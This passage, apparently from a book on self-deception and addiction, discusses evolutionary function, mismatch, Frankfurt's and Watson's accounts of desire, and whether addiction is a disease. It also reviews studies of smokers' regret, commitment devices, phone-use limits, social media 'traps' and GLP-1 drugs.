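Some people even choose a worse source of information. In *Protecting the ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022) let people choose what kind of feedback they would get. For some the feedback was about their rank in an intelligence test, and for others it was about a random number. People were less likely to pick the most informative kind when it concerned their intelligence. Many picked a kind that made bad news less conspicuous, and then gave the bad news less weight when it came. People who got the same kind of feedback about a random number did not discount it.

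Someone who makes that choice need not think, "This will fool me." She may just dislike hearing bad news bluntly. But she has some idea of where the threat lies, as does Ellen, who ignores the one email about her grades. Davidson would say that Ellen knows what is in it and Mele that she suspects, but either way she is avoiding a particular piece of evidence. The official who forges a diary to mislead herself a year later, a philosopher's invention, is acting more deliberately. The people psychologists have observed deceiving themselves in the laboratory behave much more like Ellen.

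## What counts as a malfunction

A man drinking diet cola, a woman injecting heroin and a student who won't open the email about her grades all get a good score from their own evaluators without the thing the score should track. Few people would say that something has gone wrong with all three of them. Whether a case counts as a malfunction depends on whether we ask what the mechanism evolved to do or what the person would approve of, and these two standards often conflict.

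### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, such things are often insects, so the frog gets fed. It will also snap at dark pellets that an experimenter rolls past it. Is the frog malfunctioning when it does this?

A part of the body malfunctions when it can't perform its function, as when a pineal gland fails to secrete the hormone melatonin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the leading account of functions, the *etiological theory*, which holds that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts make a sound as well as pump blood, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so a heart's function is to pump blood. The theory is a claim about history and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to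 do.

By this standard the frog's eyes, nerves and tongue are working properly, because they respond to the pellet just as ancestral frogs' did to a fly. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog has still made a mistake. Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses the signal from the eyes. Catching prey helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she takes the signal to mean "food here", which is false of a pellet. Karen Neander focuses on the system that produces the signal. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrition, and natural selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the signal to mean "something small, dark and moving", which is true of a pellet. A frog can still be wrong on Neander's account, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

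Of the two frogs, only the one with the damaged thalamus is broken. The frog snapping at pellets may be mistaken, as Millikan argues, but its mechanism works as it always did, in surroundings where this no longer brings the old benefit. This is usually called *mismatch*, and it also describes the gull chick pecking at a red rod and the rat drinking saccharin.

Whether a mechanism has done its job also depends on how we describe the job. In one of Neander's examples, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, sweet taste detects certain molecules, which makes the animal eat, which provides energy. Taste also detects a calorie-free sweetener and encourages eating or drinking, but the sweetener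 provides no energy. From here on, "biological target" means the final benefit in the chain, which is energy for sweet taste and offspring for sexual desire.

If von Hippel and Trivers are right that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, a salesman who sincerely overrates his product is mistaken, but his mind is doing what natural selection favoured. Anyone who calls this a malfunction needs a standard other than evolutionary function.

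### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, who works on psychiatric diagnosis at New York University, defines a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*: some mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure harms the person. He originally let the values of the person's society settle what counts as harm. *Addiction, the Concept of Disorder, and Pathways to Harm* (Wakefield, 2013) calls this too simple and argues that harm has to be judged by values that survive deeper reflection. Authorities once claimed that runaway slaves and Soviet dissidents were disordered. Even if some of them did have a minor brain dysfunction that made them less tolerant of oppression, they had no disorder, because their societies were wrong to judge the results harmful.

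Dysfunction is also harder to establish than it may seem. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders*, which applies Wakefield's definition to survey data, does not treat drinking despite known harm as sufficient evidence. Many people drink against medical advice, and they may simply want to drink very much. Curiosity can lead chimpanzees to put up with electric shocks to look out of a window, but people don't generally consider this an addiction.

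In the hardest cases, a mechanism works properly and leaves the animal in a bad state. *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2020) retells Wakefield's example of a gosling. Goslings imprint on the first thing they see after hatching and follow it. This is normally their mother, but this gosling sees a passing fox. Her brain works as it should when she imprints on the fox, and a gosling that failed to do so would have a faulty brain. But even if she never meets another fox, she will keep ignoring her mother and will probably starve. Wakefield concludes that she has a mental disorder without a brain disorder, and that addiction can be similar. The brain's mechanisms for making choices stop working properly when they encounter substances they did not evolve to handle.

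Wakefield (2017), replying to the neuroscientist Marc Lewis, who regards addiction as a product of normal learning, again argued that addiction is a disorder because the brain becomes sensitized to things it was not designed for. That can't be the whole reason, since our tongues were not designed for sucralose either, and tasting it as sweet is not a disorder. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, whom Wakefield quotes in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, opposed a broad diagnosis of behavioural addiction because people so commonly seek pleasure despite harmful consequences.

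Frances's point does not affect one difference between the frog and the gosling. A frog returned to its pond goes back to eating flies, but the gosling's trouble persists when her surroundings return to normal. This suggests testing whether a person's problem also persists after such a change. The participants in Hall's trial ate less when they moved from ultra-processed food to the other diet, so they resembled the frog. A former heroin user who still feels a strong pull from old cues years after his last dose is closer to the gosling.

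But the test doesn't remove all value judgements. *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* points out that one trait can be both an advantage and a disadvantage in evolutionary terms. So there may be several accurate descriptions of what has gone wrong in an addicted person, and people's values affect which one they choose. For example, a strong response to cues for reward may help an animal find food and also lead a drug user back to his dealer. Observers may then disagree about whether the mechanism has failed or worked too well.

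### Desires about desires

People needn't care what their desires evolved to achieve. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, who enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. Natural selection favoured this habit only because it keeps the kimu away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu don't know this, and would happily walk towards a red flag planted among the predators.

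Sexual desire is a real case of the same kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a person might want sex and not babies, though the babies may be what mattered for evolution. Contraception lets her have sex while preventing the pregnancy that the desire evolved to bring about. She knows this, and it is why she uses it. Writers often use this example when comparing evolution with the training of AI systems.

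The other standard is therefore what the person would approve of. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, gave an influential account of this in 1971. *Free Will* (Watson, 1982) reprints his essay along with Watson's objection to it. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, to understand his patients better, without wanting to give in to it. More often, someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, and thinks having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

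He illustrates it with three addicts who have the same physical condition and cannot resist the drug:

- The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and always struggles against it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When it loses, he can say that the force that moved him was not really his own.
- The *wanton* has no view about which of his desires should win. He may think carefully about how to get the drug, but never about whether he wants to be moved by his craving for it. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons.
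- The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to restore it. It would have moved him whatever he preferred, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because this is the will he wants to have.

If the standard is a person's second-order volitions, meaning which desires they want to be moved by, then an evaluator that steers an addict towards the drug is malfunctioning if the addict is unwilling but not if the addict is willing. This standard can't be applied to a wanton, who has no second-order volitions.

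Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If a man wants a drink and also wants not to act on that desire, the second desire conflicts with the first, but that doesn't explain why the second is more truly his own. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, in which case he is what Frankfurt calls a wanton with respect to those desires. A third-order desire would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and argued that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, which leaves no further question about higher-order desires. Watson thinks this is arbitrary, because refusing to consider higher-order desires doesn't give the desire the man stopped at any special authority.

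Watson proposes that people have *values* as well as desires. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would defend, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good life. She usually asks first which action is worth taking, and only then, if at all, which of her desires she would like to act on. Values also differ from conscience. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though she sees no reason to stay.

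The cool moment is hard to identify, because a desire can change a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. Watson describes people who think something worth pursuing only while they crave it, and who judge otherwise before and after. This suggests comparing people's judgements beforehand with their judgements afterwards. Suppose a man plans on Friday to have two beers, has eight on Saturday because each seems a good idea, and wishes on Sunday that he had stopped at two. His Friday and Sunday judgements agree with each other and conflict with Saturday's. Someone who buys a diet drink has no such conflict if it does what she bought it for.

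This test fails when the experience changes the person judging it. Suppose that a woman dreads becoming addicted to heroin, becomes addicted anyway, and a year later says that she has never been happier. We can't dismiss her later view just because the experience produced it, since we usually trust people who have learned to love music that once bored them. But we can't simply accept it either, because the drug may have altered the process by which she judges it. Treatment could reverse her opinion again, but it would also have changed her.

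Agreement between the two judgements isn't conclusive either. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions its citizens to want the lives they lead, so they would approve both beforehand and afterwards. Watson thinks Frankfurt's account can't explain what is wrong with this, and concedes that his own can't either. Both accounts need a condition on how a person came to approve. Self-deception raises a related difficulty, because the student who avoids her results can't consider whether she approves of her false belief without starting to see that it is false. We have to ask what she would think if she knew, and her answer may depend on how bad the results are.

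### How the standards come apart

The table combines the two standards. Its biological target is the benefit at the end of the chain, and approval means the person's considered judgement.

| | Person approves | Person objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological target met** | A hungry woman enjoys a ripe peach | A man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil gives in to them and fathers a child |
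| **Biological target missed** | A couple use contraception; a dieter sweetens his coffee without sugar | An unwilling addict takes heroin |

The man who fathers a child, adapted from an example of Watson's, has nothing biologically wrong with him. If he calls his desire a malfunction, he is judging it by his own values. The reverse happens with contraception and sweeteners, where the desire misses its biological target but most users don't mind. They would have reason to complain if the product didn't do what they wanted, for example if the dieter made up for the missing sugar by eating more cake.

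People can also object when they get the biological benefit without the score. Watson imagines a life in which tasteless capsules supply all our nourishment and we never feel hungry. Many people would feel they had lost something, because they value eating as well as being fed. So people can want the pleasure an evaluator gives, and enjoying a sweet taste without calories is not necessarily a second-best version of eating.

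The willing addict is the most awkward case for the table, because he belongs in the same cell as the dieter who sweetens his coffee. Both miss the biological target and approve of what they are doing. If approval is enough to rule out a malfunction, there is no more wrong with the addict than with the dieter. Wakefield could say that the addict has a disorder, since his choices harm him whether he minds or not. To reach the same verdict without appealing to biology, one would have to show that the drug caused his approval. Even that may not be enough, since the dieter likes sweet coffee partly because he has been drinking it.

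### Is addiction a disease?

In 1997 Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that addiction is a brain disease. In *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (2021), Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues defend the weaker claim that changes in the brain make harmful choices more likely. They no longer hold that such a disease must be chronic. They also accept that brain scans can't distinguish an addicted person from anyone else, and that addicted people can often choose well.

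For them, the critical question is whether addictive behaviour mostly comes from healthy brains responding normally to circumstances, or from altered brain circuits that promote bad choices even in normal circumstances. This is close to asking whether addicts are more like the frog or the gosling. If heavy users choose much like other people once they are in ordinary surroundings, that should count against the disease view.

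Lee Robins found some evidence of this kind by following American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam. According to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, only 5% of them were still addicted in the first year after they came home. Like frogs returned to the pond, most of these men did better once they were back in their usual surroundings. But they had left behind the war in which they started using heroin, whereas someone who becomes addicted in his home town usually has to recover among the same streets and friends.

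Other arguments for the disease view are harder to test. Heilig and colleagues ask where choices come from if not from the brain. But all choices come from the brain, so this can't distinguish diseases from ordinary behavior. Blithikioti (2025) separates a broad sense of "brain disease", which applies to mental disorders automatically, from a narrow sense, which requires a unified account of a brain dysfunction that precedes the mental dysfunction and is independent of it. Findings about the brain could refute only the narrow claim. Heilig and colleagues also argue that the label is justified because it helps people get treatment. That argument depends on the label's effects, and Wakefield notes that believing addiction is a brain disease apparently increases stigma.

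In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, Neil Levy (2013) argues that even if addicted brains are dysfunctional, addiction is not a brain disease, because a brain disease must be enough by itself to impair a person and addicts are impaired only in certain circumstances. Most people addicted to caffeine, for example, are not impaired. Wakefield replies that a New Yorker's pollen allergy is a disorder even if she could escape it by moving. He also compares addiction with tuberculosis, which is an infectious disease even though most infected people never fall ill.

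### Choice and the remission figures

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks addicts choose to use drugs, though not wisely. In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) relies on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans, in which people who had ever been dependent on a drug reported how long the dependence lasted. Half of those dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at harmful levels within four years. For marijuana, half had stopped within six years, and for alcohol, within sixteen. Only 16% of those who were still dependent were in any kind of treatment, including self-help groups.

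Each year a roughly constant share of the remaining users quit, and the figures imply that this share was about 16% for cocaine, 11% for marijuana and 4% for alcohol. The rates did not fall the longer people had been addicted, which is evidence against the idea that drugs steadily destroy the ability to stop. People also gave ordinary reasons for quitting, such as money, fear of the law, and wanting their children's or parents' respect. Heyman argues that people recover from addiction for the kinds of reasons behind other major decisions, and that nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease this way.

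He argues that people choose something so harmful because they consider too narrow a range of consequences. Given how the user feels, taking a drug can be the best option each evening, even if the year as a whole goes badly. People who start to consider the year, or their family, may stop. On this account, drug use doesn't require a broken mechanism, but it fails the person's own standard whenever she considers the wider consequences.

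Heilig and colleagues reply that the survey counted too many people as addicted. One study asked people whether they had *ever* been dependent on alcohol, then asked again five years later. The true answer can't change from yes to no, but some people's answers did. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men who met the criteria the first time met them again. In a community sample, only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men did. So some people who seem to have recovered may never have been clearly addicted.

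The survey analysis also left out opioids. Fewer than 30% of opioid addicts who survive 10 to 30 years are stably abstinent by then, and opioid addicts die at about 15 times the rate of the general population. Heyman accepts that a minority of addicts don't recover. For example, more than 15% of the alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their sixties. The remission figures are good evidence that most people who meet the usual criteria can stop, but much weaker evidence about the severe cases that doctors see.

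Heyman's view would be hard to defend if incentives did not affect quitting, or if long use made quitting steadily less likely. So far the evidence on incentives supports him. Cocaine users who were paid to abstain, and taught about the drug's effects, stayed off it longer than those in a 12-step programme. Heilig and colleagues accept such results but argue that they don't rule out disease. They cite a 1940 study in which chimpanzees dependent on morphine normally preferred a banana to the drug, but preferred the drug when in withdrawal. An animal can respond to alternatives and still have a condition that changes how much it values them.

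### Strong desires, plans and identities

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu go further than Heyman. They argue that an addictive desire is a strong appetite for something pleasant, of the same kind as hunger or lust, and that its strength alone doesn't show that the addict has lost control or acts against his values. On this view, people call addiction a malfunction partly because they disapprove of the pleasure. The view would be wrong if addictive desires differed in kind from ordinary ones. The Parkinson's patients whose medicine gave them new compulsions and the cocaine users who worked for doses they couldn't feel are a problem for it, because neither group seems to have been pursuing an especially intense pleasure. Foddy and Savulescu could answer that people sometimes act on ordinary desires without enjoyment too, as when someone finishes a bag of crisps he stopped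 enjoying halfway through.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts plan ahead. In their model, using a drug now makes using it later more attractive, and the user takes this into account from the start. Suppose a year's cigarettes cost $600 and are worth $500 to a new smoker, but $800 to someone who smoked the year before. Leaving health aside, someone planning over two years will start, because she loses $100 in the first year and gains $200 in the second. If the government announces that next year's price will be $750, the second year's gain falls to $50 and she won't start, even though today's price hasn't changed.

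The model therefore predicts that people will smoke less now if they expect higher prices later, so an announced price rise should reduce smoking before it takes effect. Economists have found this pattern in cigarette sales, but the evidence is weak because Auld and Grootendorst (2004) showed that the usual test on such data also makes milk look addictive. The model also implies that, barring bad luck or new information, a user's judgment of a choice beforehand should match her judgment of it afterward. That is hard to reconcile with a smoker who resolves every January to quit and regrets each year that she didn't.

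Hanna Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, rejects the view that addiction is a diseased brain taking over, and Publishers Weekly reports that she also rejects any one-size-fits-all theory. She asks why people keep using drugs that are ruining their lives, and why concern for themselves doesn't make them stop. Pickard (2026) takes her title, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine*, from experiments in which a solitary rat could press a lever for cocaine and had little else to do. The Society of Addiction Psychology's *What would you do alone in a cage with nothing but cocaine* (2026) notes that both rats and people respond differently when they have alternatives or company.

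One explanation she considers is identity. She asks readers who don't think of themselves as addicts to imagine that they do. For people with that identity, stopping may mean losing their sense of who they are and perhaps the only people they know. They may hate what heroin does to them and still not want to become people who don't take it, which makes them hard to class as either willing or unwilling addicts in Frankfurt's sense.

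Because Pickard allows for many explanations, no single case can refute her. The most damaging finding would be one brain abnormality that was present in nearly all addicted people, appeared before their troubles, and explained their drug use regardless of how lonely or poor they were. That would also give Leshner's original claim the evidence it has lacked. Without such a finding, her approach has to prove useful case by case, by identifying what keeps a particular person using drugs and predicting what would help that person stop.

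## Whether people regret these habits and try to stop

*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong, Hammond and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey of more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking, and the figure was nearly the same in each country. Fong and colleagues thought this cast doubt on some economists' view that people who start and continue smoking are doing what is best for themselves.

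But people can answer a survey without having to act on what they say. Other researchers have offered people ways to restrict themselves, or asked them to put a price on giving something up, and those results are much less uniform.

### What people say

*Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) found less regret in a 2014 survey of American adults, where 71.5% of smokers regretted starting. The two surveys had different samples, so the gap may not reflect a change in attitudes.

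Smokers' plans to quit vary more between countries than their regret does. According to *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, 66% of South Korean smokers in 2020 intended to quit, but only 35% intended to do so within six months. The six-month figure was 43% in Canada, 33% in the United States and 10% in Germany, although Canadian and American smokers had expressed almost identical levels of regret.

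Some smokers may say they regret smoking because they think they should. Fong and colleagues found more regret among people who believed that smoking is not socially acceptable, as we would expect if some were giving the respectable answer. But disapproval can also cause sincere regret. For example, a woman whose grandchildren complain about the smell may really wish she had never started. Regret was also more common among people who had tried to quit more often, which is harder to explain as an attempt to give the respectable answer.

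Even sincere regret need not mean that the original decision was a mistake, because someone can make a good bet and lose. If 90% of gamblers lose a little and 10% win a lot, most will wish they hadn't played, even if the game was worth playing. Smoking is not much like this game, because its pleasures are common and its worst harm, death, affects nearly half of lifetime smokers. If people had started with accurate expectations and judged smoking worthwhile, we would expect many more of them to be content. However, the survey reached only current smokers, so it over-represents people who found quitting hard. It was more likely to include someone who had smoked for thirty years than someone who had quit after two.

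People also complain about their phones, but more mildly. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a survey of about 2,000 American adults. Social media use and smartphone use were among the five activities that people most often said they did too much or too little, along with exercise, saving for retirement and eating unhealthy food. About 40% wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, and 41% often or always had at least one symptom of more severe addiction. Yet only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. Unlike most smokers, who wish they had never started, most of these people seem to want a phone but to use it less.

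### A deposit that smokers could lose

A *commitment device* is an arrangement a person makes now to restrict or penalise her own later choices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Customers could deposit but not withdraw money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

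An account that can only cost a smoker money appeals to someone who wants to quit, expects to be tempted, and would like to make giving in more expensive. It is no use to a smoker who wants to quit and expects to follow through, or to one who wants to go on smoking. Becker and Murphy's model excludes smokers who would want the account, because in it a user's later choices match their plans.

Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, nearly three-quarters said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, 18% said they wanted to stop now, and 11% signed up. Smokers who already avoided places that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign up, which suggests they knew they struggled with temptation. The average smoker who signed up deposited a total of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as six months of cigarettes would have cost. Two-thirds of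 those who signed up failed to quit and lost their deposits.

A smoker who wanted to quit could still sensibly refuse the account, so the low take-up doesn't prove that most smokers didn't want to quit. Suppose the account would raise a man's chance of quitting from 14% to 34% and he would deposit 550 pesos. He has a 66% chance of losing the money, so the account costs him 363 pesos on average. He should sign only if quitting is worth at least 363/0.20, or about 1,800 pesos, to him, which is two-thirds of a month's income. Some smokers may also have refused because they wrongly thought they could quit without help.

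Convenience mattered too. About 12% signed when the bank offered to collect deposits every week, but only 4% when they had to go to a branch. A trip to the bank is a small inconvenience for someone desperate to stop. However, the collector's weekly visits also added social pressure, which may have been part of the appeal.

After a year, the researchers gave a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which between 9% and 15% had quit. The effect is large given that nine in ten people turned the offer down.

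It isn't clear that the account itself caused the offered group to pass the test more often than the control group. In the largest of the three rounds, if we count everyone who missed the test as a smoker, 18.4% of those who opened an account passed, compared with 10.7% of those who refused one and 8.5% of the control group. Because so few people opened an account, about two-thirds of the gap between the offered group and the control group came from people who refused. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the account may have made quitting seem more desirable or feasible. With numbers this small, the differences could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some smokers want to restrict themselves than that restricting themselves helps them quit.

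### Limits on tomorrow's phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes the experiment in which the surveyed phone users were taking part. It was designed to separate habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, from a self-control problem, where a person uses an app more today than she would have chosen in advance. A habit on its own may be harmless, as when someone enjoys the piano more the more she plays.

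To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The initial drop isn't evidence of regret, since people also cut down on things they like when the price goes up. The lasting drop shows that using the apps less made people want them less.

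To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set limits, and 78% still had limits that restricted their use in the final weeks. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people who expected to follow their own plans would have no reason to do.

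The researchers attribute 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They measured 22 of those minutes directly and used a model to add the effect of habit. As a rough illustration, if each extra minute of use in one period leads to 0.54 extra minutes in the next, the 22 minutes grow to 22 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …), or about 48. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

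Participants correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments stopped, but they made little use of this knowledge. Those who knew three weeks ahead that they would be paid could have started cutting down early to make the later reduction easier, as a smoker in Becker and Murphy's model would. They cut down early only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

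Allcott and colleagues also consider an objection by Carrera and colleagues, who found that people may accept a commitment device because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they choose carelessly. This objection is serious for the Philippine account, which smokers accepted or refused once, in a conversation with a bank employee. It is less serious for the study by Allcott and colleagues, because participants kept their limits for 12 weeks and those who used them more also reported more desire to cut down.

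The limits were much more popular than the savings account, probably in part because they were free and people could change them for the next day. The researchers also walked participants through setting them. Most phones come with similar tools, but people rarely use them.

Cutting down helped people only slightly on average. The payments raised a general measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better, and had no reliable effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average person only $4.62 over three weeks.

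### When everyone else stays

People can wish a product did not exist even if they have no trouble controlling their use of it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students for the smallest payment they would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to a student only if it was at least as high as her figure, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating. They then asked about two other situations. In the first, they had also asked the other participating students at her university to leave. In the second, all of the participating students there would leave, including her.

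| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after the others have been asked to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone taking part, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

We can calculate the cost of being left out from the first and last rows. The average TikTok user who stays is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok. Leaving alone would cost her another $55, making her $79 worse off. She therefore stays, and so does everyone else, although on average they would prefer the app to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and point out that it can arise among fully rational people with perfect self-control.

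Such a student's evaluator correctly ranks staying above leaving on her own, so she isn't exploiting it. She objects to the options that other people's choices leave her. The experiment matters for interpreting regret because researchers who asked only whether users wished TikTok didn't exist would have counted her along with people who can't stop using it.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked TikTok and Instagram users who wanted the platforms gone why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram. Fewer mentioned addiction. Only 5% of the students wanted to live in a world without map apps, so they did not simply dislike technology.

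Students' stated preferences did not always match the prices they gave. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. The pricing question concerned a month on campus rather than the whole world, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on either measure alone. The prices also come from a self-selected group, because around half of those who started the surveys declined to take part in the pricing exercise. Those who did take part put the chance that everyone would really be asked to leave at about 45%.

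### Medicines that weaken the desire

A commitment device makes it harder or more expensive to act on a desire, without changing the desire itself. Disulfiram, a drug for people with alcohol problems, works similarly by making them ill if they drink. Naltrexone instead makes drinking less rewarding by blocking the brain's opioid receptors. Both are approved treatments in the United States, but Gray (2026) reports in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* that the public knows much less about them than about GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite.

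Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found that 11% of American adults were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss, up from 3% in 2024. Another 4% had taken one and stopped, about a quarter of everyone who had tried one. Some may have stopped because they had reached the weight they wanted, and others because of side effects or the price.

A woman who takes semaglutide to lose weight is paying to make food less attractive. This would be a strange purchase if all she wanted was as much pleasure from food as possible. She is judging her appetite by another standard, such as her health or her looks, and changing it accordingly. A dieter who relies on willpower may have the same standard, but he tries to resist his appetite rather than change it.

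Her choice is stronger evidence than a survey answer because she pays for it and it may make her feel sick. But it doesn't show that her appetite was malfunctioning. People take painkillers for a broken leg even though the pain is working as it should, and her appetite may have been a normal response to the kind of food that Hall's participants ate.

Many people who turn these drugs down may have the same aim. In a March 2026 poll, Axios (2026) asked people who were not interested in the drugs why. About half preferred to manage their weight through diet and exercise, 38% worried about side effects, and a third weren't trying to lose weight. Only 16% mentioned the cost, although list prices exceed $1,000 a month.

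People who volunteer for alcohol trials more clearly object to their desire to drink, because many of them have sought treatment for it. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) describes a trial led by Copenhagen University Hospital in people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder. The trial had 108 participants (Psychiatric News, *GLP-1 Drug Significantly Reduces Problem Drinking in Individuals with AUD, Obesity*), who received therapy along with either weekly semaglutide or a placebo. After 26 weeks, the share of days on which they drank heavily had fallen by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo (MIMS, *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity*). The drug clearly helped, but people who wanted to drink less and had a therapist also cut back considerably without it.

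*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that in a smaller trial of 48 people, semaglutide reduced craving and the number of drinks people had on days they drank, but not how many days they drank. In another smaller trial, of 50 people, semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking days but missed the trial's main target, according to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026).

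*GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. We would expect this if the drug reduced "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense. But *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* notes that only 58 of the 127 patients (46%) completed the exenatide trial, compared with 81% in the Copenhagen trial.

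Gray also describes a survey in which nearly half of the drinkers who started a GLP-1 drug said they cut back on alcohol within three months. Most presumably took the drug to lose weight or treat diabetes. For them, drinking less was a side effect, so it is weak evidence that they had disapproved of their drinking. Some may also have cut back because alcohol is fattening.

### Which judgment to trust

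Nayak and colleagues point out that most smokers regret starting, yet the vast majority continue. People's actions can conflict with each other as well as with their words. A phone user who sets a limit on Monday and tries to get round it on Tuesday has made two choices, each with consequences for her, and we can't tell from her behaviour which one to count as her real preference. This is a problem for the skeptical view that what smokers do shows what they really prefer and that their regret is just talk.

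A person can also consistently regret starting a habit and choose to continue it. A smoker may be right both that he should never have started and that a month of withdrawal would be too much while he is looking after a sick parent. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who can't resist the drug, this smoker may be able to stop but have decided to wait. Both would give the same answer to the survey question about starting again.

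Studies of self-control usually treat what people chose in advance as the better choice. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, so the 31% of use they attribute to such problems is a mistake only if the advance choice was better. There is good reason to trust that choice, because people aren't being tempted when they plan. But they also know less about the day ahead, and can't foresee, for example, that a friend will message them with bad news ten minutes after their time limit runs out.

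In the phone experiment, some participants who reached their limit could extend it, but only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. A brief urge may pass in that time, while someone with a good reason to continue can wait. This seems fairer than treating either the earlier plan or the later urge as final. The test is imperfect, because a person who gives up after fifteen minutes may have lost patience without changing her mind. Not everyone has this conflict, since about 42% of the participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

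## When people accept the reward signal or the comforting belief

Smokers who wish they had never started and phone users who limit their own use object to something their evaluators lead them to do. Other people get a high score without reaching the target it is meant to track, and don't object. Some haven't noticed that anything is missing. Others would once have objected, but their standards have changed, perhaps because of the experience. Others know what they are missing and value the state anyway, like Frankfurt's willing addict. Only this last group has considered exploiting an evaluator and approved of it, so we need to know which reason applies in each case.

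Electrodes in the brain ought to provide the clearest cases, because they can raise the score with no food, drug or companion involved.

### Rats that worked for current

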